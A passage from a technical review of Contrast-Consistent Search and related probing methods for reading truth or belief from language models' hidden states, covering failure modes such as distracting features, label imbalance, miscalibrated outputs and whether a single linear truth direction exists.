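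In the last two rows, the "No" text has the state (−t, −s). For example, s might record whether an answer describes something pleasant, in a dataset where each pair contains one pleasant and one unpleasant answer. Both directions, and every mixture of them, now have a consistency loss of zero. The result therefore depends only on the confidence loss, which favors s. If the weights can grow without limit, the loss can approach zero along either direction, but training lowers it faster along s.

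The confidence loss helps a probe find truth if truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs. Otherwise it leads the probe to whatever difference is more prominent. Schouten and Bloem think the loss usually helps, because researchers build the pairs to differ in truth, which often makes truth one of the leading components.

EleutherAI found a similar pattern with an objective whose terms could be weighted separately. Averaged over all layers, the best settings rewarded variance and gave no weight to negation consistency, although EleutherAI's researchers had suspected that rewarding variance was unprincipled. These settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for an equal mix of the two terms. This is only weak evidence for the pattern, because EleutherAI describes all these effects as small and the test used models trained to make systematic errors.

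### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem conclude that CCS should look for relative contrast consistency. The two scores in a pair should cancel out along a direction in which the scores are large enough for the cancellation to be meaningful.

One way to write this is to take the variance of a − b, as in the principal-component method, and subtract the variances of a and b. By the formula above, this leaves −2 × covariance. Because the hidden states have a mean of zero, this equals the average of −2ab over all pairs, which is large and positive when the two scores are large in magnitude and have opposite signs. Starting from a + b instead gives the same directions in reverse order.

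Finding the best direction is then a standard problem in linear algebra. The average of −2ab equals wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix computed from the hidden states:

A = −average of (h₁h₂ᵀ + h₂h₁ᵀ)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the states for the "Yes" and "No" texts. To maximise wᵀAw while keeping the length of w at 1, set the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero. This gives

Aw = λw

The vectors that satisfy this equation are the eigenvectors of A. Each one's eigenvalue λ equals the average of −2ab along that direction, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A computer can calculate it directly, without a sigmoid, a random start or any training.

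In the toy case with a shared s, the eigenvalue is 2 for t and −18 for s, so the method selects t. If s also flips, the eigenvalues are 2 and 18, and the method selects s. This version therefore still selects the feature with more variance when more than one feature flips. Schouten and Bloem's other version divides the variance of a − b by the sum of the two separate variances. If s also flips, this ratio is 2 for both directions, so they tie. Neither version can identify which of the two features is truth.

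On real data, the two versions performed about equally well. They matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable, and elsewhere they scored between its worst and best runs.

CCS and the first eigenvector also worked in places where the principal-component method failed. Schouten and Bloem read some hidden states at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer. For statements about cities, the top principal component scored 51%, CCS 98% and the first eigenvector 99%. For Amazon reviews, the figures were 53%, 93% and 93%. The second principal component scored 97% and 92%, so the differences did contain the information, but some other feature had a larger variance. A feature that varies independently in the two texts adds to the variance of a − b, while its contribution to ab averages to zero. These cases limit Emmons's conclusion. Good pairs are often enough if the probe reads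 the answer token, but the choice of objective can matter a great deal at other tokens.

Fry and colleagues had earlier tried a loss that penalises the size of a + b and rewards the size of a − b, with an adjustable balance between them. It best reproduced the directions found by CCS when at least 90% of the weight was on keeping a + b small. The most accurate settings often put nearly all the weight on making a − b large, which amounts to the principal-component method. These settings averaged 75.6% accuracy, 4.5 points more than CCS. But Fry and colleagues used labels to choose the balance, so a fully unsupervised method might not achieve the same gain.

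### When the leading direction is sentiment

COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, is a real counterpart to the toy case with a flipping s. Each question describes an event, and the task is to pick which of two other events is more likely to be its cause or effect. Over 30 random starts, CCS had a median accuracy of 55% at the answer token, little better than guessing, and a best of 68%.

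Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the leading eigenvector evidently represented sentiment. In one question, a host served dinner to his guests. The answer in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2, and the answer in which they were gracious scored −2.3. In another, a man cut into a long line. Confronting him scored 2.3, and smiling at him scored −2.9. The unpleasant event scored higher both times, although it is the less likely answer in the first question and the more likely one in the second.

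The leading eigenvector was 53% accurate at identifying the right answer, and the second was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. So Llama-2 did represent which answer was more plausible, but the pairs also differed in sentiment, which was more prominent. Schouten and Bloem needed the labels to learn that the second direction was the useful one.

The eigenvalues, which can be computed without labels, could have served as a warning sign. If a dataset isolates one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for Amazon reviews. For COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the eigenvalues were more evenly spread. Schouten and Bloem consistently saw this kind of spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

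The absence of a warning is less informative. One dominant eigenvalue is evidence that the two texts in each pair differ mainly in one feature, but that feature could be sentiment, or anything else that flips between them, rather than truth.

### Random starts and rival directions

When CCS could find any of several features, the random starting weights can determine which one it finds. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS 30 times on SNLI at the answer token, changing only the starting weights, and accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. On number comparisons, every run scored 100%. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also saw more variation between starts with CCS than with the principal-component method.

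The directions vary in the same way. Fry and colleagues trained 20 CCS probes for each combination of model and dataset. The average cosine similarity between probes was 0.99 for film reviews in UnifiedQA's decoder but only 0.30 for Amazon reviews in GPT-Neo, where CCS was also much less accurate.

Even when the result is stable, other directions may also work well. Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy declined only slightly over all 20.

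In a post accompanying the original paper, Burns suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so a few extra bits of information would be enough to pick out its actual beliefs. Roger replies that mixtures of the 20 directions are often good candidates too. Choosing whether to include each direction already takes 20 bits, and there may be more than 20 of them.

However, the 20 probes may not detect 20 different things. When Roger removed a single direction from the hidden states, the difference between the average true state and the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. Twenty perpendicular directions could each have a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with that difference, which may be enough to classify well if the states vary little along them in other ways. Each probe would then partly measure the same difference. A reader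 of Roger's post found a similar drop with artificial data, so the drop may come from linear algebra rather than from how language models store truth.

### Unbalanced labels

Subtracting the group means removes the truth signal entirely if "yes" is the correct answer to every question. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that a smaller imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers also harms performance, but less severely.

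Suppose "yes" is correct for 90% of the training questions. If true texts have the value 1 and false texts −1, the "Yes" texts average 0.8 and the "No" texts average −0.8. Subtracting these averages changes the values for a question whose answer is "yes" from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and −0.2, which keeps the order but shrinks the gap by four-fifths. If the model represents another question with the answer "yes" more weakly, with values of 0.5 and −0.5, subtraction gives −0.3 and 0.3, and even a probe along the correct direction outputs "no".

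In experiments on two of the original datasets, the damage was smaller than this might suggest. Performance on film reviews dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80. For RTE, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this happened at 10/90. But rebalancing the questions requires knowing the answers, which CCS is supposed to make unnecessary.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. When every training solution was correct, CCS and the principal-component method did much worse than with balanced data. When every solution was incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data. The argument about averages predicts failure in both cases, so it can't be the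 whole explanation.

The same researchers tried a task closer to the intended use, telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. In practice nearly all the available examples would be safe, and when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled examples from a simple, unrelated task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

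### Is the output a credence?

Burns and colleagues describe the outputs of CCS as probabilities. A probe that measured a model's degrees of belief would be more useful than one that only sorted claims into two groups, but the loss gives little reason to expect CCS to do this. It penalises outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 for a claim and its negation, even when they match the model's degrees of belief, but does not penalise outputs of 1 and 0.

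To compare the loss with the Brier score, suppose someone who is 70% sure of a claim reports x for the claim and 1 − x for its negation, with x at least 0.5.

expected Brier penalty = 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x²

CCS loss = (1 − x)²

The Brier penalty is lowest at x = 0.7. Its second term, 0.3x², penalizes confidence in the claim if the claim turns out to be false. The CCS loss has no such term because it never uses the truth of the claim. It rewards confidence regardless of calibration, so it is lowest at x = 1 however unsure the person is.

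The outputs are not all 0 or 1, because a linear probe with limited weights can't give every text an extreme value. The values in between could happen to reflect degrees of belief, but they didn't when Fry and colleagues trained CCS on BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions about short passages, using a large version of UnifiedQA. The probe trained on hidden states from the model's decoder was 98% accurate, even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. The probe trained on hidden states from the encoder gave much more confident outputs but was only 52% accurate. Someone who read the outputs as credences would have trusted the less accurate probe. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop describing the outputs as probabilities.

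The probe's outputs may still be useful for ranking answers within one dataset. In *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, Byun and Baker accepted an answer only if the probe's outputs for the two texts differed by more than a threshold. Using RoBERTa on film reviews, they could accept 29% of the answers with 99% of those correct. A similar filter on the model's own output scores could accept only about 8%. On Amazon reviews the figures were 39% and 10%. Part of the advantage comes from the probe's higher accuracy, and Byun and Baker needed labels to choose the thresholds. Their filter did not noticeably improve calibration. They conclude that it can pick out a reliable group of answers but can't robustly assess how reliable any single answer is.

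A good credence should also be less extreme for claims that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments and measured how much of the variance in a probe's scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that the scores were equally spread out on both kinds of claim, and 100% would mean that the political statements all got the same score. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and a model might represent some value judgments as clearly right or wrong. Still, some of the methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of over 0.8, but none of the unsupervised methods reached a share of 60%, which means their scores were nearly as extreme for political opinions as for mathematics.

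## Why negation consistency does not single out belief

Even if the outputs of CCS are not credences, the method might still sort claims into those that a model believes and those that it doesn't. Burns and colleagues' case for this has two premises:

1. If a model has beliefs, they are negation-consistent, so its credences in a claim and in the claim's negation add up to 1.
2. Few other features of the hidden states are negation-consistent.

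If both are true, a probe that stays consistent over many questions has probably found the model's beliefs, or at worst one of a few alternatives.

The first premise could be false, because people hold inconsistent beliefs and models might too. The second premise is more doubtful. In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind challenged it with two theorems and a series of experiments.

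### Every set of answers can reach a loss of zero

Take any property f that is either 1 or 0 for each question. It doesn't need to have anything to do with the right answer. For example, f could be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters. Now define a probe that outputs f for the "Yes" text and 1 − f for the "No" text. Then

consistency loss = [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0

confidence loss = [the smaller of f and 1 − f]² = 0

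answer = [f + (1 − (1 − f))]/2 = f

The confidence loss is zero because f is always 0 or 1. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are cats birds?" has 12, so the letter-counting probe assigns "yes" a probability of 1 for both questions and incurs no loss.

The proof works because the loss compares the two texts in a pair but not one question with another. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to answer 400 yes–no questions, and each has a loss of zero.

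A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, because a sigmoid never reaches either. The other theorem covers probes with any outputs. Start with any probe and any list of answers that it should give instead. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the list, replace both of its outputs, a and b, with 1 − a and 1 − b. Then

consistency loss = [(1 − a) − (1 − (1 − b))]² = [1 − a − b]²

answer = [(1 − a) + (1 − (1 − b))]/2 = 1 − [a + (1 − b)]/2

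Subtracting each of the probe's outputs from 1 leaves the consistency loss unchanged but switches the answer between "yes" and "no", unless it was exactly 0.5. The corrected confidence loss also stays the same, because it treats 0 and 1 alike. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The total loss is 0.02 in both cases, but the answer changes from 0.85 to 0.15.

With the original confidence loss, the total in this example would change from 0.05 to 0.02. The theorem doesn't really depend on the correction, though, because swapping a and b also reverses the answer and leaves both versions of the loss unchanged. So the answer to any single question can be reversed without changing the loss, which is a larger problem than the fact that CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one.

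### What a linear probe can express

Both theorems treat a probe as a function that can give any output for any text. A linear probe is far more limited because it applies the same weights to every text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such arbitrary probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

The limitation may matter little on the training questions. Each hidden state of Llama-2-13B contains 5,120 numbers, and 600 training pairs supply only 1,200 texts. A probe therefore has enough weights to fit almost any set of answers, provided that the hidden states are not close to being linear combinations of one another. But a probe that merely fitted 600 arbitrary answers would do no better than chance on new questions. CCS often does much better than that, so something must favour useful directions.

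The theorems imply that when a probe finds knowledge, it does so because of how the model arranges its hidden states, together with the choice of prompt and the training procedure, and not because of the loss. Farquhar and colleagues argue that there is no principled reason to expect these factors to favour knowledge over other prominent features.

### Bananas and sheds

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. They used the 11-billion-parameter T5, Flan-T5 (a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions), and Chinchilla. For each setting they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starts and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss.

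In one experiment, both prompts in a pair contained the same film review, but one called its sentiment positive and the other called it negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both prompts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of both prompts in the rest.

Without the extra words, CCS, the principal-component method and k-means clustering all identified the sentiment well in Chinchilla. Adding the words reduced all three to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The principal-component method and k-means now sorted the reviews by their last word, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did the same with 100% accuracy.

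The distracting word had less effect when the task was to identify the topic of an encyclopedia entry. In Chinchilla, the principal component still tracked the right answer, while CCS sometimes tracked the answer and sometimes the word. Flan-T5 was also less affected by the word.

CCS can miss the sentiment even when the extra words haven't stopped the model from representing it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeats Farquhar and colleagues' experiment on Mistral-7B with random words and separate test questions. The labelled probe was 94% accurate, so the hidden states still contained the sentiment, but CCS was only 53% accurate. Farquhar and colleagues' labelled probes also did well, but this is weaker evidence because they measured accuracy on the training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can hardly fail.

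### How a probe can find a word that both texts share

The result is puzzling because CCS should ignore anything the two texts share, including their last word. Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, raised this objection soon after the result was published.

The probe must detect a combination of the last word and the answer. In the table, A is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and B is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed".

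| End of the text | A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The product A × B takes opposite values on the two texts in a pair, so it satisfies the consistency loss. Half of the "positive" texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", as do the "negative" texts, so the product averages zero in each group and subtracting the group means leaves the product unchanged. A probe along this direction outputs "positive" for every "Banana" review and "negative" for every "Shed" review.

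A linear probe can't construct the product from A and B. Its score has the form uA + vB + c. To match the signs in the last column, u + v + c and −u − v + c must both be positive, so c must be positive. But the two middle rows require c to be negative. A linear probe can therefore find the product only if the model already represents it along a direction of its own. Apart from its sign, the product is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

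Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found that models do represent such combinations of unrelated properties, which Marks had thought very unlikely and had set out to disprove. Marks added "Alice:" or "Bob:" to the start of statements about cities, half of which contained "not". A probe trained on labelled examples from Llama-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for that fact. The probe still worked after Marks subtracted separate means for the statements with and without "not", which is the step that CCS applies to its answer words.

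When Marks shuffled the model's weights, a probe could still detect the name, but it did no better than 75% on the combination. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether at least one of the two words is present, which is right in three of the four cases. The combination therefore seems to come from something the model learned. It may not occur in every model, since a reader who tried a similar test on another model got no higher than 75%. Nobody has settled why models would represent these combinations. One suggestion is that a model computes each feature slightly differently when another is present, and that a probe can detect the difference.

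In Marks's data, the combination was much less prominent than either "Alice" or "not". This should help ordinary labelled probes avoid picking up such combinations, since they can use the more prominent simple features. CCS is more likely to pick them up, because subtracting the means removes the answer word and the consistency loss penalises whatever the two texts share, which leaves mostly combinations with the answer.

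Truth is itself one of these combinations, since an answer about a review's sentiment is true when the answer word, "positive" or "negative", matches that sentiment. This is the product in the table with the review's sentiment in place of the last word. A rule that excluded such combinations would therefore exclude truth too. The premise that there are few alternatives holds only if models combine just a few properties of a question with its answer, and Marks's results are some evidence that they combine more.

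### Alice's opinion

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a person's opinion to the prompts, which is a more realistic distraction than a random word. They described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the prompt gave Alice's verdict, positive or negative at random, and then asked for the speaker's own view. In Chinchilla, CCS and the other unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's actual sentiment. Stating the verdict once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5, but in Flan-T5 the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated the verdict several times.

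Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether Alice's word and the final word are the same. That match is again a combination of a word shared by both prompts with the answer. This explanation is simpler than the claim that the probe reads Alice's beliefs, and it fits the results equally well. The experiment is good evidence that an opinion in the prompt can distract CCS, but it is not evidence that the model represents what Alice believes.

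A further experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. Each prompt gave three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics for a short text, then asked about a fourth text. In the altered version, Alice was an anti-capitalist who always chose wrongly if the text was about a company. Half of the fourth texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which of the probe's two groups to label true, so that consistently wrong answers about companies would count as errors.

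Almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on companies but did well on every other topic. The probes differed only in their random initialization. Someone who trained a single probe could easily get one with this fault and would not see the problem from its performance on other topics.

However, the final line of each prompt was a statement about which topic Alice chose. If Alice refuses to choose "company", a statement that she chose the other topic is true. The probes that tracked Alice's choice may have classified the sentence correctly as written and failed only at the task the researchers intended.

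The effect also seems fragile. The principal component and k-means kept identifying the right topic. With both versions of the prompt, probes on Flan-T5 were accurate and probes on T5 mostly separated companies from everything else. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports that an attempt to reproduce the effect on three other models failed.

### The wording of the prompt

CCS can give different results with different prompts even if nobody has planted a distraction. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used a plain prompt, one with instructions to read each question literally and avoid popular myths, and one that gave the same instructions to a "Professor Smith". In Chinchilla, accuracy was worse with the plain prompt, especially for the principal component and k-means methods. The differences were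 less systematic in the other two models.

A repetition on Mistral-7B in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, with a similar dataset called CommonClaim, gives average accuracies for each prompt.

| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such instructions. For Mistral, at least, the labelled probe was equally accurate with all three prompts, which is evidence against the idea that the instructions create more knowledge to detect by making the model check the answer more carefully. The instructions seem to have made truth more prominent in the hidden states without making the states more informative about it. Anyone using CCS without labels would have no way to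 know which prompt works best.

Farquhar and colleagues also take the high agreement between CCS and the principal-component method as a sign that future methods built on other principles will have similar trouble. But both methods reward opposite scores within a pair, so their agreement is weak evidence about methods that don't.

### Low loss and chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann found a starker failure with simpler texts. They paired plain statements with their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", instead of adding "Yes" or "No" to a question. They trained CCS probes on the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, using statements about science and about companies.

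| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average output without "not" | Average output with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

All three losses are far below the 0.2 that a constant output can achieve, so the probes are excellent by the method's own standard, but their accuracy is close to chance. In two of the layers, the probe had clearly learned to detect "not". About half of the statements in each group were true, so a probe that detected truth would have averaged about 0.5 for both groups. In the remaining layer, the probe found some other consistent feature that was equally useless for detecting truth.

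Subtracting the group means should have prevented this, and for a linear probe it probably would have. After the subtraction, a linear probe's average score is the same for both groups, which makes averages like 0.99 and 0.01 very hard to produce. The probes in the table are small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can tell the groups apart by the spread or shape of their hidden states. Levinstein and Herrmann say they tried many variants with similar results, and accuracy was always between 50% and 57%. A CCS probe can therefore have a nearly perfect loss when its answers are worthless, though it may be that only more flexible probes detect "not".

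### Whose beliefs are coherent?

CCS checks only one law of probability, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that checking all of them would still not single out belief. A probe could track "x is true and commonly believed" instead of x and be just as coherent. The negation of this longer statement is "x is false or not commonly believed", and the probabilities of the two add up to 1, as they do for any statement and its negation.

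The example doesn't transfer directly to CCS. If x is true but obscure, neither x nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that property would output about 0 for both, and the consistency loss would rule it out. The probe could avoid this only by treating any sentence with "not" as a denial of "x is true and commonly believed", which is another combination of the kind Marks studied.

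Another of their examples, "most people believe x", is more convincing. When most people share a view on a question, they believe either the claim or its negation but not both, so this property passes the test. A perfectly coherent person's opinions would pass every coherence test, including those involving "and" and "or", even if the person were wrong about most things. The laws of probability restrict how beliefs fit together, but they don't determine whose beliefs they are or whether they are true.

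Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem in practice because a model can better predict what different political groups and cultures write if it represents what they believe. Future methods with stricter conditions might ignore the word "banana" but could still pick up the beliefs of a simulated person.

### Are there only a few candidates?

Burns expected a model to have only a few truth-like features and acknowledged from the start that one of them might represent what people believe. On an ordinary question, a model might compute both whether an answer is true and whether a person would call it true. Computing whether Bill Gates would call it true would be of little use unless the prompt mentioned him. If there are only a few such features, researchers could find one truth-like direction, search for others that are uncorrelated with it, and choose from a short list.

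Burns also proposed a way to tell the feature for the model's own belief from the feature for human opinion. On questions too hard for any person, the human-opinion feature should give a probability near 0.5, while the model-belief feature should give a confident answer if the model knows more than people do. This requires probes whose outputs reflect uncertainty, and the outputs of CCS probes do not reliably do so.

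Farquhar and colleagues reply that models can represent many features, including the opinions of various groups and famous people. Neither side offers a count. Roger's 20 perpendicular directions suggest that a search would return more than a few candidates, though some of these directions may reflect the same feature. Varma suggests looking beyond consistency, for structural differences between how models represent truth and how they represent other things.

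The experiments with Alice don't refute Burns, because the prompts mentioned Alice, and Burns made an exception for opinions that the prompt brings up. Naturally occurring distractions are harder to dismiss. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used datasets in which each text could be classified in two ways, with a prompt that clearly specified one of them. On political claims, most methods detected whether a claim leaned left or right better than whether it was true. On online comments, they picked up toxicity more than the property that the prompt asked about. Combining several principal components avoided the political distraction but not the toxicity, and no method was consistently reliable.

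### Removing distractions before training

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* introduces cluster normalisation, which targets the banana problem. The method first averages the two hidden states in each pair. Features that flip within the pair, such as truth and the answer word, cancel out, while shared features remain. An algorithm then clusters similar averages, which should separate the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews. Finally, the method subtracts the group means separately within each cluster.

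The table of products shows why this works. Across the whole dataset, A × B averages zero among the "positive" texts, so subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged. Within the "Banana" cluster, it equals 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting those means reduces it to zero. Truth remains after the subtraction because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

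On Mistral-7B the gains were large for the planted words but less even for Alice's stated opinion.

| Distraction | Method | Usual subtraction | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

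With the usual subtraction, most CCS probes classified sentiment no better than chance once Alice's opinion was in the prompt, but only a few predicted her opinion instead. Her opinion had a stronger effect on the probes in some of the other models, though still a weaker one than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

The same arithmetic creates a risk. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so its sentiment remains in the pair's average. If the algorithm put all the positive reviews in one cluster, subtracting that cluster's means would erase the truth signal, as it does in any dataset where every question has the same answer. The results show that this happened little, if at all, in these tests, but someone without labels couldn't easily check.

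Cluster normalisation also can't remove a feature that flips within pairs, like the sentiment of the two possible answers in COPA, because such a feature cancels in the average and forms no clusters. It also made almost no difference to the effect of prompt wording: with the plain, literal and professor prompts, CCS scored 65%, 74% and 76% with normalisation, and 66%, 73% and 76% without it. The researchers conclude that the method deals with distracting features but does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge that the model simulates.

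### Checking four texts at once

Another approach keeps CCS as it is and tests its results more strictly. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired harmful statements with safe ones on the same topic, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs, one statement was the other with "not" added. Each statement appears with "Yes" and with "No", so the probe gives four outputs per topic. Two measures then compare them:

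contradiction index = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

polar consistency = ±½{[p(safe, yes) − p(harmful, no)]² + [p(safe, no) − p(harmful, yes)]²}

The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency is close to zero if accepting the safe statement goes with rejecting the harmful one. It is negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. For example, if the probe outputs 0.92 for the safe statement with "yes" and 0.08 with "no", and 0.11 for the harmful statement with "yes" and 0.89 with "no", the contradiction index is 0.17 and polar consistency is 0.001.

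Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Switching between the "not" pairs and the dataset that included reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes were therefore responding to more than an extra token. They also can't have relied on the presence of "not" alone. It appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a rule based on it would be about 53% accurate.

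These comparisons cover only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate, and measuring that accuracy requires labels. About half of the layers in the larger models met this threshold, but only 19% of those in the smaller models did.

Sadiekh and colleagues say they want to evaluate probes, not improve them, and the method can expose contradictions that the CCS loss misses. But a good score doesn't show that a probe has found belief. A probe that consistently favoured the harmful statements would score almost as well as one that favoured the safe ones. The first theorem also extends to all four texts. For any yes–no property f of the topic, a probe can output f for the safe statement with "yes" and the harmful one with "no", and 1 − f for the other two. The CCS loss, the contradiction index and polar consistency are then all zero, even if f is only whether the topic's name has an even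 number of letters.

A test can exclude a property like that only if it links different claims to one another, as in the check with "and" and "or" that Burns and colleagues proposed. Such a test would still accept the opinions of any coherent person the model represents.

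## Whether models have one linear direction for truth

Training a probe on statements that people have labeled true or false removes one difficulty with contrast pairs, because the probe is unlikely to track a random word like "banana" that doesn't correlate with the labels. But it may still track something else that correlates with truth in the training set. Researchers check for this by testing the probe on other kinds of statements. If a model has one linear direction for truth, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about chemistry, sentences with "not" and sums.

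### The first labelled classifiers

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell collected about 6,000 simple statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Their classifier was a nonlinear neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and its input was the model's hidden state at the last token. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

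Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reran the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got very similar figures. At layer 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, the original classifier averaged 83%, with 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Prompting a language model with a few worked examples gave about 54%.

So the classifier had learned something that carried over to new topics. But it was a network with hidden layers, which can combine features in ways a weighted sum can't, so its success doesn't show that there is a single direction for truth. The training statements were also nearly all affirmative.

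### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and tested it on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained one set of classifiers on affirmative statements about other topics and gave another set extra training data, including the affirmative version of every test statement and several hundred negated statements about a different topic.

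| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts, extra training | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies, extra training | 57% | 63% | 60% |

Without the extra training, five of the six results on negations are below 50%. A classifier that ignored "not" would give each negation the same answer as its affirmative version, so if it was right about 82% of the time on affirmative facts, it would be right about 18% of the time on negated ones. The actual accuracy on negated facts is 37–41%, between that figure and the 50% expected from guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly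 more general cases.

### Probes that transfer between topics

Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner data and linear probes. They wrote simple statements about things the models had very probably learned: where cities are, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers between 51 and 99 is larger. They then added negations and statements joined by "and" or "or", and tested the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

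In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons transferred about equally well to Spanish translations whether they used logistic regression, the difference of means or CCS, and all three methods exceeded 95% accuracy. In the smallest model, the difference of means transferred less well than the other two. Adding negated statements about cities to the training set also helped, mainly because the probes then did better on negated statements about Spanish.

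A probe could get such results by detecting how probable a text is, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. This link does not hold for negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.89 across the negated Spanish statements, compared with 0.95 across the affirmative ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes must have detected more than the probability of the text.

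The truth direction sometimes differed between kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements with "larger" and those with "smaller" separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they shared one. Statements about cities and their negations separated along opposite directions in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, then along perpendicular directions, and in later layers along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggested that early layers represent something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether the statement is "Paris is in France", which is true, or "Paris is not in France", which is false.

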